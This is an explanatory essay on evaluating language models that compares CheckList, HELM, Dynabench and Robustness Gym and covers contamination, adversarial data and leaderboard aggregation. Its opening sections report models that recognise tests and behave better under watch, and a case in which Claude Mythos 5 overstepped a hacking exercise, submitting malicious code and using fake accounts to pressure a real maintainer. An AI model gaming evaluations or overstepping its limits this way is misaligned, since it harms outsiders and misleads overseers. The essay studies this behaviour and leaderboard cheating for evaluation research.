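When CheckList was used to test BERT, it was reasonable to assume that the model would treat a test sentence like any other. Current models often remark in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test, and some then behave differently. Chinese models do this too. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that within a few months they went from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American models.

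An incident in July 2026 showed that models can also mistake a real situation for a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with real internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer, whom it had described as simulated, to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

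Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident without internet access. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With about four or more, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but with all 16 it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added an instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A short question-and-answer test would have shown that the model understood the limits, but would not have predicted what it did in a long task.

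They then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Anthropic's newer models had much lower rates, at 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. GPT-5.5 also had a rate of zero.

These rates could be too high or too low. A model that believes its surroundings are fake may behave worse than it would in real use, because it thinks nobody can be harmed. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its rate of 32% may be too high. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, but Anthropic's newer models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say with confidence that the newer models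 are better aligned. These figures depend on what models write in their reasoning, and a model might notice a test without mentioning it.

In a LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tests the effect directly by adding one line to a task that tempts models to cheat. The line says that the environment belongs to a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. With this line added, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that merely mentioning an evaluation has little effect, because the added line also hints at what the benchmark measures.

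CheckList is probably the most exposed of the four designs to the problem of models recognising tests, because its tests are short and artificial, and each has one purpose, which is usually obvious. Recognising a negation test won't help a model that can't handle negation, so the problem hardly matters for tests of ability, but it matters a great deal for tests of conduct, such as fairness or respect for limits. A model can behave well on inputs that look like tests and badly on others. HELM's measures of bias and toxicity have the same weakness, especially because its prompts are public.

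Dynabench is less affected in one respect by models recognising that they are being tested. A model may well recognise a strange message as an attempt to trick it, but if the trick works anyway, the failure is real. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model believed it was in a simulation. A low error rate is harder to trust, because the model may have behaved differently when it recognised the test. Robustness Gym's subpopulations are the least affected if they come from records of actual use, because the model responded to those inputs before anyone chose them for a test.

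## Whether a benchmark should change as models improve

A test can also become too easy as models improve, wherever its inputs come from. HELM gave every model the same published questions, so anyone can compare a model tested early with one tested later. Dynabench collects new questions once models have mastered the old ones. That keeps the test hard, but a score of 60% in one round doesn't mean the same thing as 60% in the next. CheckList and Robustness Gym users have to choose between old and new questions less often, because they usually test their own system and can keep old tests while adding new ones. The choice matters most for public benchmarks that rank many models over several years.

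### How a fixed test wears out

Models can saturate a benchmark before its release. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) recall that the organisers of SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, asked researchers for difficult tasks in 2019 but had to leave out most of the submissions because BERT already did at least as well on them as a majority vote of crowdworkers. Two years later, models had effectively saturated the eight remaining tasks, on which BERT had done poorly.

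Detecting an improvement also takes far more questions when scores are near 100%. Going from 80% to 81% removes 5% of a model's errors, as does going from 98% to 98.1%. Bowman and Dahl write that the second improvement takes two orders of magnitude more test data to detect. The usual formula for comparing two independent samples gives a factor of only about 12, because scores near 100% also vary less by chance. Even at that factor, a test set of 5,000 questions would have to grow to about 60,000.

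Contamination is harder to notice than saturation, because when a benchmark's questions leak into training data, the higher scores look like progress. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets should be Contamination-Resistant*, cite earlier studies that put contamination at 45.4% for C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, by 2023. They also cite a 13% drop in a Mistral model's accuracy on a clean imitation of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. New questions can also be harder than the old ones, so a drop like this is better evidence of contamination when people have taken both tests, as they did in the SQuAD comparisons.

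### Why the target model does worst

Dynabench avoids both problems at first, because new questions have had no time to leak and the current model fails them by design. But choosing questions this way puts that model at a disadvantage. Suppose model A gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and those 200 become the new benchmark. Model A then scores zero, and every other model's score depends on how many of A's errors it shares.

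| Model | Errors on all 1,000 questions | Errors on A's 200 | Score on the new benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 200 | 0% |
| B, whose errors are unrelated to A's | 200 | 40 | 80% |
| C, an improved version of A | 100 | 100 | 50% |

C makes half as many mistakes as B, yet B scores 30 points higher. Models built from the same base tend to share errors, so those that share A's base lose points when A does.

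Bowman and Dahl's main objection to selecting examples that a target model gets wrong is that a researcher can then top the leaderboard with a model that makes different errors, even if it doesn't make fewer. Someone could do this deliberately by training a model without the text used to train the target. They also object that the selection removes whatever the target already handles well, so the benchmark may stop testing skills that the task requires.

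They would rather keep the fixed test and improve it through better coverage of the language people use, more careful labels, more or harder questions, and separate measures of social bias. They would still allow occasional adversarial competitions to compare how hard it is to find valid failures in different systems. That seems a good use of Dynabench's interface, because people would attack each model separately, so no single model's errors would define the test.

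In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured the bias with automatic filtering, which is much cheaper than paying people to write examples. They used SNLI, MultiNLI and two multiple-choice common-sense datasets. For each dataset, they partly trained an "adversary" model and took its internal representation of every example, a list of numbers. They fitted many weak classifiers to these numbers, each on a random part of the training data, and removed the test examples that the classifiers usually got right. They repeated the fitting and removal until there was little left to remove. They did this with 18 adversaries, then scored separately trained copies of the same 18 models on the remaining examples.

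Filtering with stronger adversary models produced harder tests. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest DeBERTa model, where guessing would score about 33%. On both NLI datasets, the filtered scores were so close that a few questions could change the ranking, and the order depended heavily on the choice of adversary. On the multiple-choice datasets, better models still tended to rank higher.

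Almost every model fell several places in the ranking when the adversary shared its base model, and none rose. Random reshuffling can't explain this, because it would have moved some of the weaker models up.

The filter also favoured examples on which human annotators had disagreed, especially when the adversary was stronger. Phang and colleagues can't tell how many of these examples are hard, ambiguous or mislabelled. Whatever the mix, a ranking that depends on them is a poor basis for choosing a model, at least when the scoring accepts only the majority label.

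There is less evidence on examples written by people. Phang and colleagues trained models on SNLI and MultiNLI and tested them on Adversarial NLI. In the last two rounds, most models did about as well as guessing, the largest DeBERTa models did better, and RoBERTa, the model the examples were written to fool, did markedly worse than guessing. But only two of the models they studied had been targeted in this way, so they draw no firm conclusion about how much being the target lowers a model's score.

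### Several targets and all past rounds

Kiela and colleagues anticipated this bias, so they used two kinds of model as targets in the fourth round of Dynabench's NLI task. This helps, but it mostly spreads the penalty over two model families. In the example above, 40 questions fool both A and B. A model with the same overall accuracy but unrelated errors would still score about 80% on those 40, while C might score only 50%. Phang and colleagues also suggest combining adversaries, but warn that this would cost much more and still favour examples with disputed labels.

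Dynabench also keeps the data from each round, so researchers can score a new model on every round so far. Kiela and colleagues list tracking progress through the rounds as a benefit. This restores comparison over time and would show if a model has got worse on older examples. However, each past round is fixed, so it can saturate and leak, and it stays biased against its target model, the one annotators were trying to fool. Phang and colleagues advise against judging a dataset's difficulty by the model that helped to create it. For the same reason, a leaderboard should probably mark the target models' scores.

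### What the loop can guarantee in theory

Dynabench is also meant to produce better models by letting developers train on each round's failures. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) worked out how much improvement this process can guarantee. Their basic model of the process has three steps.

1. Developers train a model that is wrong on at most a share ε of the current data.
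2. Annotators find the model's errors among all the cases that matter.
3. The organisers mix these errors with the original data and the errors from earlier rounds, and the next round begins.

At the end, all the models vote on each case and the majority answer counts.

The generous assumptions are that annotators find every kind of error in its true proportion, all the labels are correct, there is no shortage of data, and a perfect model exists. The scarcity of "when" questions among those that fooled BERT suggests that real annotators fall well short of the first assumption.

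If training were also perfect (ε = 0), no model would repeat an earlier model's mistake. At most one of three models would then be wrong on any case, so their majority vote would always be right.

With imperfect training, a short calculation gives the size of the remaining error, assuming that the original data are representative and the mix has equal parts. The first model is wrong on at most ε of all cases. Those errors make up half of the second round's data, so the second model can be wrong on at most 2ε of them. The two models are therefore both wrong on at most 2ε² of all cases. The same reasoning gives at most 3ε² for the first and third models and 6ε² for the second and third. The vote fails only where at least two models are wrong, so

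error of the vote ≤ 2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε²

If each model may be wrong on 5% of its data, the vote is wrong on at most 2.75% of cases. If each may be wrong on 1%, the limit is 0.11%. Above about 9%, this simple bound is no better than ε, the error rate allowed for each model. The guarantee also weakens when the original data differ much from the cases that matter, and a developer would most want it then.

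Three rounds of model building are enough for this guarantee, and more rounds can improve it by at most a constant factor. For any larger number of rounds and any way of weighting the data or the votes, Shirali and colleagues construct a case in which the vote still has an error rate of at least ε²/8. The error persists because a model can forget what was learned in earlier rounds. For example, after 19 sets of errors have been added, the data consist of 20 equal parts. A model that may be wrong on 5% of the data could then fail every example in one part, losing everything learned from that round, and still meet its target.

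This is a worst case, so it doesn't mean that a fourth round is useless. Also, 11ε² is 88 times ε²/8, so later rounds could remove many errors without contradicting the theorem. To test less contrived cases, Shirali and colleagues simulated the process with small models on SNLI and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They kept only examples that another model had already classified correctly, so that a perfect score was possible, and gave extra weight to each new model's errors instead of hiring annotators. The vote's average error levelled off above zero on both datasets, and CIFAR-10 runs that began badly tended to stay bad.

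Disputed labels add to the problem. If the labels of some cases are random, no model can learn them, so annotators keep submitting them as model errors. When these cases are more common than the errors allowed in training, they can become a substantial part of the data. Phang and colleagues' filter favoured disputed examples for a similar reason.

A design with nine rounds of annotation lowers the error further. The organisers run three rounds, combine the three resulting models by vote, and ask annotators to look for the combined model's errors. They do this three times, each time adding the errors of the earlier combined models to the data, and finish with a vote among the three combined models. This guarantees an error of the order of ε³. With ε at 5%, and ignoring the constants, the error falls from 0.25% to about 0.01%. The rounds have to run one after another, so nine would take a long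 time for most projects, and Shirali and colleagues think that adding further levels may be impractical.

### Twenty rounds with real annotators

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds of data collection with crowdworkers, compared with three in the original Adversarial NLI. To make this affordable, they used only ten passages, with 550 new hypotheses per round. One group of workers wrote with no model present, another tried to fool a RoBERTa model that never changed, and a third tried to fool one that was retrained after every round. The researchers then trained models on each group's data and compared them on 979 test examples that experts had written without a model.

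Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the third group made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. It was right 84.4% of the time, which implies that the model trained on ordinary data was right about 79% of the time. People were right 93.2% of the time.

The table shows three other comparisons, in per cent. The first row shows whether the data also help ALBERT, a model that nobody had tried to fool. The other two measure familiar shortcuts, so lower figures are better.

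| | No model | Unchanged model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of ALBERT after training on the data | 83.1 | 84.6 | 85.8 |
| Accuracy of a classifier that sees only the hypothesis | 75.4 | 69.3 | 69.7 |
| Entailment among hypotheses that mostly repeat the passage's words | 54.2 | 49.2 | 47.3 |

ALBERT made about 16% fewer errors with the third group's data than with ordinary data, compared with 26% for RoBERTa. Much of the benefit therefore carries over to another model, but some may be specific to the target's family. The shortcuts also weakened but did not disappear.

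These results don't conflict with the theory, which concerns the worst case and a vote among models. Wallace and colleagues stopped at 20 rounds because progress on their validation data was levelling off. A more serious limitation is that the training and test examples came from the same ten passages. On two outside test sets, including the one that McCoy and colleagues built to expose reliance on shared words, none of the three kinds of data made much difference. Each adversarial example also cost about twice as much. Many rounds can evidently produce better training data for familiar material, but the experiment provides no evidence that they help under distribution shift.

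Wallace and colleagues used a fixed test set to judge the results because they needed to compare one round with another. Their study therefore didn't test whether a changing benchmark ranks models fairly.

### Cheating on HELM Lite

*Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* illustrates the case against fixed public tests most clearly. It describes six models that researchers trained on HELM Lite's test sets. The models came from the BART, T5 and GPT-2 families and had between 23 million and 220 million parameters. In one experiment, the researchers trained each model on nine of the ten scenarios and held out the tenth. The table compares some results for two BART models when OpenBookQA was held out with the best scores on the public leaderboard on 1 May 2025.

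| Scenario | Best on the leaderboard | BART, 69 million parameters | BART, 23 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 80.9 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 88.5 | 82.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.6 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 98.0 | 98.6 |
| WMT (translation) | 26.2 (Palmyra X V3) | 73.8 | 90.6 |
| Google searches, no passage given | 50.2 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 99.8 | 87.7 |
| OpenBookQA (held out) | 97.2 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.0 | 0.0 |

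The larger of the two models beat the leaderboard's best score on all nine scenarios it was trained on, and the smaller did so on eight. Some of these scores would look suspicious, since no real system came near 90 on translation. A careful cheater could stop training earlier to get a believable lead.

The zeros on OpenBookQA exaggerate the contrast a little. Guessing among four options gets about 25%, so the BART models were probably not giving answers in the right form. GPT-2 scored between 19% and 32% on the three multiple-choice scenarios when each was held out, which is about what guessing would give.

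A held-out scenario works like a private test, and here it usually exposed the cheating. It did not for the Google searches, which HELM Lite includes twice, once with a passage that contains the answer and once without. Three of the models scored between 68% and 76% on one version after training on the other. With the no-passage version held out, all three scored over 70%, compared with the leaderboard's best of 50.2%. A private test gives little protection when it overlaps with a public one, and these two versions presumably share many questions and answers.

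Another exception looks like a mistake. GPT-2 scored 96.7 on translation when that scenario was supposedly held out, higher than when it was included, while the BART models scored below 3.

Rewording a benchmark's questions is an easier check for memorisation than writing new ones. Models' scores generally fall on the paraphrased questions, while their ranking changes little. The stable ranking suggests that few models owe their position to knowing the exact wording, but it doesn't show that the models hadn't seen the questions. If they had all trained on the same leaked questions, their scores might all fall by a similar amount. The fall doesn't prove memorisation either, because a paraphrase can be clumsier than the original. Developers could also evade the check by training their models on paraphrases.

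### Hidden, dated and randomised questions

Many organisers now keep the answers or the whole test private. This prevents direct copying, but *CapBencher* (2026) points out that developers can still overfit a hidden test by using the scores they get back. Suppose a developer submits 100 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80%, to a hidden test of 1,000 questions. If their scores varied independently, the best version would score about 83% by luck. Real versions of one model share most of their errors, so the gain would be smaller. Four years of competition on SQuAD produced little sign of such overfitting, so it is probably less of a danger than leaked questions for most benchmarks.

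Secrecy has other drawbacks. Outsiders can't check a hidden test for faults like the missing passages in HELM's Arabic leaderboard. To test a commercial model, the organisers usually have to send their questions to the company that runs it. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (2023) recommends demanding a way to exclude such questions from training. For published test data, it recommends encryption and a licence that forbids sharing altered copies. Encryption should prevent accidental contamination, but anyone who wants to cheat can decrypt the file.

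Organisers can avoid the need for trust by recording when each question first appeared and scoring a model only on those written after its training data end. This protection is temporary, and *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* warns that the same is true of unseen test data in general. Each new model needs newer questions, so two models released a year apart may have few questions in common. A new question can also closely resemble an old one that the model has seen.

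*CapBencher* describes a way to publish a test and still detect overfitting. The organisers give each question several logically correct answers and pick one at random as the official answer. A question might ask for 3 × 6 plus either 1 or 2, so that 19 and 20 are both correct. A model that has not seen the official answers should match at most about half of them, even with perfect arithmetic. On 400 such questions, that is about 200, give or take 20, so a score of 240 would be strong evidence that the answers had leaked.

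However, the test becomes less sensitive. Two models that would score 80% and 90% on ordinary questions would score 40% and 45% on these, and it would take roughly eight times as many questions to tell them apart with the same confidence. A cheater who knew about the limit could also keep their score just below it.

Durmus, Guo and colleagues at Meta instead put a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, into the test questions and look for traces of it in a model. They trained billion-parameter models from scratch on data that deliberately included watermarked questions. When contamination raised a model's score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, by 5%, the watermark test gave a p-value of 0.001, meaning that a trace that strong would appear by chance about once in a thousand tests. The watermarked benchmarks remained about as useful as the originals. The detection result is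 encouraging because the method finds contamination at about the level where it starts to distort scores, but leading models are far larger and learn from far more text.

Hidden, randomised and watermarked tests can stay fixed for a while, but any of them may eventually saturate. When organisers replace one, they can preserve some comparison over time by running a group of older models on both the old and new questions. If those models score an average of 12 points lower on the new test, a new model's 70% on that test corresponds roughly to 82% on the old one. The group should exclude any models used to select the new questions, or the drop will look too large. The older models also have to remain available, which nobody can guarantee for commercial services. HELM is in maintenance mode, so its own team will not be doing this work.

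## Whether many scores should be combined into one ranking

All four projects object to judging a model by a single average, and each produces many scores instead. But a shop that needs a complaint assistant has to choose one model, so someone must weigh the scores against each other. CheckList and Robustness Gym leave this to the user. In 2021 Dynabench added a leaderboard that combines the scores using weights the user can change. HELM's original leaderboard ranked models by mean win rate, separately for each metric.

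CheckList and Robustness Gym report tables of results without combining them into one score, for good reason. In CheckList, a tester can write any number of tests for negation, so an average failure rate would depend on how many they wrote. Robustness Gym's slices overlap, so a short review that contains a negation would count twice in an average over slices.

### The mean win rate

On one scenario, a model's win rate is the fraction of the other models that it beats. The mean win rate averages this over all *S* scenarios, where *M* is the number of models:

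mean win rate = (1/S) · Σₛ (models beaten on scenario s) / (M − 1)

HELM adopted this rule because its scenarios use different metrics, and averaging scores on different scales is problematic, as Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*

Ranking models by win rate ignores the size of a win. Liang and colleagues report that text-davinci-002 led on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 62.0% to 35.4%. On questions from Google searches, asked without an accompanying passage, it led by 38.9% to 38.5%. Each lead gives it a perfect win rate on that scenario, but in a plain average the first would count about 66 times as much as the second. Neither method is obviously right, since win rate gives full credit to a small lead that may be due to chance, while one large lead could decide a plain average.

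The rule also lets other models change which of two models is ahead. Suppose A beats B on two scenarios and loses to B on a third, which puts A ahead. Two more models, C and D, are then added. If both score below A and B on the first two scenarios and between them on the third, B moves ahead of A.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, against B only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
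| B, against A only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| A, with C and D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| B, with C and D | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 7/9 |

B now leads, although neither A's scores nor B's have changed. This reversal violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition from voting theory that requires the order of two candidates to depend only on how the voters rank those two.

The new order is defensible because adding C and D shows that A is last on the third scenario, which could not be seen by comparing only A and B. But the size of the effect depends on how many such models are added, so the company that owns B could help it by entering several mediocre models that beat A on that scenario.

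### Why no other voting rule solves the problem

A different way of combining ranks would not remove every such problem. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats tasks as voters and models as candidates, then applies a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950. The theorem covers rules that rank three or more candidates from any possible set of votes. It considers two conditions, independence and the condition that A ranks above B whenever every voter prefers A to B. According to *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021), only a dictatorship satisfies both. A dictatorial benchmark would copy the ranking from one task, whatever the results on the others.

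The theorem doesn't apply to a plain average, which uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. But using one means assuming that a point is worth the same on every task.

Reversals also occur in real data. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) used HELM's results on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. They ranked models by their average place on three metrics, which were accuracy, response time and answer length. This method gives the same order as the mean win rate when there are no ties. On world history, Claude 3 Opus came third among 15 models, ahead of Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. When the researchers added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, Claude fell to fifth, behind both. Llama 2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude's place on speed but not GPT-3.5's. They found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

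Comparing models two at a time and letting the majority of metrics decide would satisfy independence, but it may not produce a ranking at all. These are three models' results on formal logic:

| | Accuracy | Response time (seconds) | Answer length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length, so each model loses to another on two of the three metrics. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 subjects, but only by searching over sets of three metrics. This cycle also depends on giving a difference of 0.17 bytes the same weight as 25 points of accuracy, which few users would do.

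Majority voting among metrics produces no cycles if their rankings are single-peaked. This means the models can be put in one order, perhaps from smallest to largest, so that each metric ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it on either side. The condition held on all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics that Gordienko and colleagues tried, or about 41%. Some of the other combinations may also be free of cycles, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. A benchmark's organisers can check for cycles before they choose how to combine the metrics.

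### How the Dynascore works

Dynabench's leaderboard has a different problem, because it combines quantities with different units. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes software that runs every submitted model on the same kind of machine and measures its performance (accuracy or F1), speed in examples per second, memory use, fairness and robustness. Fairness is the share of answers that stay the same when the software changes names or gendered words, and robustness is the share that stay the same after changes such as typos and paraphrases.

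The software then converts each metric into points of performance:

1. It turns every metric into something users want more of. Memory used, for example, becomes memory saved out of 16 GB.
2. It sorts the models by performance. For each neighbouring pair, it divides the difference in the metric by the difference in performance, ignoring the sign.
3. It averages these ratios to get an exchange rate. If the average is 2 GB per point, saving 2 GB is worth one point of performance.

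The combined score is the Dynascore:

Dynascore = Σ weight · (metric / exchange rate)

Ma and colleagues gave performance a default weight of 0.5 and the other four metrics 0.125 each, because equal weights would favour useless models that are fast and need almost no memory.

The exchange rates are based on an idea from economics. If developers typically give up 2 GB of memory for one more point of accuracy, the method treats the two as equally valuable to users. Ma and colleagues offer the rates only as a starting point, which is wise, because often there is no trade-off to observe. On NLI, the five best models rank in the same order on robustness as on performance, yet the method treats each gap between them as if developers had given up one for the other.

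Near-ties in performance cause a bigger problem. On the same task, the models ALBERT and T5 differ by only 0.13 points in performance but by 8.44 GB in memory. That pair gives a rate of 65 GB per point and raises the average for all six pairs to about 12 GB. With the default weights, cutting memory use from 16 GB to zero would then make up for only a third of a point of performance, much less than a user would likely expect from memory's listed weight of 12.5%.

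Without T5, the published figures give a rate of about 1 GB per point. The order of the remaining models would stay the same, but DeBERTa's lead over RoBERTa would shrink from 0.22 to about 0.06. A model's Dynascore therefore also depends on which other models are included, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that scores will change as developers add models.

A model that always gives the same answer gets 100% on the fairness and robustness measures, a weakness they share with CheckList's invariance tests. On sentiment analysis, such a baseline gets a combined score of 57.94, just above the 57.39 of FastText, a simple older classifier, even though FastText's F1 score is 17 points higher.

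Ma and colleagues also tried a simpler conversion, measuring how many standard deviations each result lay from the average, but it could produce worse rankings. On NLI, it put both BERT and T5 below the constant-answer baseline, although their F1 scores were about twice the baseline's.

The leaderboard's best feature is that users can change the weights and see how the ranking changes. When Ma and colleagues gave more weight to speed and memory on sentiment analysis, FastText rose from last place to third, T5 dropped from third to below fourth, and DeBERTa stayed first. DeBERTa is therefore a fairly safe choice, but third place depends largely on the user's preferences. Ma and colleagues chose not to combine different tasks, because some tasks are more closely related than others and would bias the total.

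### How far rankings move

Zhang and Hardt measured how unstable rankings can become. For 11 benchmarks that use win rates, including three based on HELM, they ranked only the top fifth of the models. They then searched for the lower-ranked models that would change that order most if added. In more than half of the benchmarks, at least one model could move by half the length of the list or more, which is six places in a list of 13 models.

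For benchmarks that average scores, Zhang and Hardt replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This should leave the order of the models on that task unchanged, but it brings their scores closer together, so the task counts for less in the average. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, one of 100 models could move about 85 places. Zhang and Hardt call such changes irrelevant, but they allowed nearly all of a task's answers to become random, which almost removes the task. When they required at least half the answers to stay correct, a model could still move about 45 places.

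The more the tasks differed in how they ordered the models, the further the overall ranking could move. The correlation between the two was 0.96 for benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 for those that use win rates. These shifts in ranking are worst cases, found by searching for the most damaging change, so ordinary additions will usually have less effect. Some trade-off between variety and stability is also to be expected. A benchmark made of 100 copies of one task would have a perfectly stable ranking, but 99 of the tasks would add no information. When tasks measure different abilities, there may be no single correct order, and small choices then decide which model comes first. HELM was designed to cover varied uses, so its overall ranking is especially exposed to this problem.

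Perlitz and colleagues studied a less extreme change, using HELM's results for 37 models. They made 1,000 random draws of 16 scenarios from HELM's 16, allowing repeats. An average draw leaves out almost six scenarios and counts some of the others more than once. Neighbouring models at the top changed places 22% of the time. This fell to 14% when they counted each of the 40 datasets within the scenarios separately. They found that removing a low-ranked model could change the leader, and concluded that discussing HELM's top model was pointless.

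Asking more questions would not have helped much, since the ranking stayed nearly the same with a tenth of the questions per scenario. HELM's *Efficient Benchmarking* guide now explains how to run a reduced version like this. Organisers with a fixed budget should cut questions before they cut scenarios. Models further apart in the ranking were also easier to order. With a quarter of the computing, models two places apart swapped less than 5% of the time on average.

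The 22% figure is calculated as if HELM's scenarios were a random sample of all the tasks that might matter. Liang and colleagues chose them deliberately, so the figure doesn't apply to someone who cares about exactly those 16 uses, but hardly anyone does. Nine of the 16 scenarios are question answering, which makes up 56% of the mean win rate, while sentiment analysis makes up 6%. A shop that wants to sort complaints would choose very different weights, and weighting the scenarios equally is as much a judgement as any other choice.

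### How much cheating it takes to reach first place

A ranking also gives developers a reason to cheat, and some rules for combining scores make cheating easier than others. In a 2026 study, Gordienko and colleagues asked how many of MMLU's 57 subjects a developer would have to train on to reach first place. They used HELM's results for 22 models and treated each model in turn as the cheater. They assumed that training on a subject's test questions gives a perfect score on that subject and doesn't change the scores on other subjects.

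When a ranking uses a plain mean, a model can take the lead through large gains on a few subjects. Suppose a model trails the leader by an average of 5 points across 57 subjects, or 285 points in total. If it scores 40% on each of its five weakest subjects, raising those scores to 100% adds 300 points and puts it ahead.

With the mean win rate, a perfect score on a subject only moves the model to first place on that subject. A model that was fifth gains four wins out of 21, and the leader loses one if it had been ahead of that model. The gap on that subject then narrows by 5/21, or about 0.24. A model that trails the leader by 0.10 on average has to make up 57 × 0.10 = 5.7 across the 57 subjects, so at that rate it needs perfect scores on 24 of them.

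The table gives the results, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Rule | Models that need at most five subjects | Median number of subjects needed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 13.64% (0 to 31.58) | 16 (13 to 22) |
| Median score | 9.09% (0 to 18.18) | 23 (19 to 28) |
| Majority in pairwise comparisons | 4.55% (0 to 11.54) | 29 (28 to 29) |
| Mean win rate | 4.55% (0 to 11.54) | 44.5 (41 to 50) |

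The percentages in the middle column are less precise than they look because they cover only 22 models, so 13.64% is three models and 4.55% is one. That one must be the existing leader, which is already first without cheating. Two other models could reach the top with five subjects under the plain mean, and none could under the mean win rate. The intervals overlap widely, so this column is weak evidence for either rule.

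The medians are much better evidence. The mean win rate also had the highest median on a set of 24 reasoning tasks with 4,507 models, where the median model had to cheat on 22 tasks, compared with 13 under the plain mean. Strong models need to cheat on fewer tasks. For the six models with the highest mean scores on MMLU, the median was 6.5 subjects under the plain mean and 21 under the mean win rate.

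Gordienko and colleagues also proved that, under the mean win rate, finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to cheat on is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. This difficulty offers little protection in practice, because their analysis of every model under all four rules took about two hours on a laptop.

Their assumptions favour the cheater, since training on leaked questions may raise a score only partly and can harm other skills. But *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* trained tiny models on HELM Lite's questions and showed that full success is possible. The number of subjects may also be a poor measure of effort. MMLU's subjects contain only 14,042 test questions and are available together, so a developer willing to train on 16 subjects could easily train on all 57. Having to train on more tasks would matter more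 on a benchmark whose tasks came from separate sources, some of them private.

Gordienko and colleagues note that HELM's developers switched HELM Capabilities from mean win rate to mean scores in 2025, because a model's mean win rate depends on which other models are present and reacts strongly to small differences in scores. The switch stopped new models from reversing the order of existing ones, but it made cheating on a few tasks more effective. Reversals are likely on leaderboards that many new models join, while cheating is the greater worry where the questions are public and first place is worth money.

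### Whether people would use a table without a ranking

Defenders of rankings reply that people tend to ignore a table with dozens of scores. Without an overall ranking, journalists and buyers will probably sort by accuracy, which gives every other metric a weight of zero. Ma and colleagues add that leaderboards influence what researchers build. When only accuracy counts, developers have little reason to make a model smaller, faster or fairer.

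This is a strong argument for offering some ranking, but not for any particular way of combining the scores. It is weaker for CheckList and Robustness Gym, whose users are often repairing a model they already have. A developer who learns that the complaint assistant fails on negation knows what to fix and doesn't need to know how it ranks against 30 other models.

People who have to choose can rank systems without turning every metric into points. The shop could first rule out any assistant that misses more than 1% of urgent safety messages or takes longer than two seconds to reply, then choose the most accurate of the rest. These limits are judgements too, but staff can discuss them more easily than how many gigabytes a point of F1 is worth. If one assistant is better than another on every measure, the shop can prefer it without using weights.

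A public leaderboard serves many users, so it cannot apply one user's limits. Ma and colleagues use a default order that users can change, which seems the best available solution, provided the page also explains what each weight means in practice. Leaderboards should put less emphasis on exact ranks. Perlitz and colleagues found that even the full HELM benchmark could separate models only into groups of about two, so listing models in such groups would be more accurate than naming a winner.

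## Whether more capable models still need separate robustness tests

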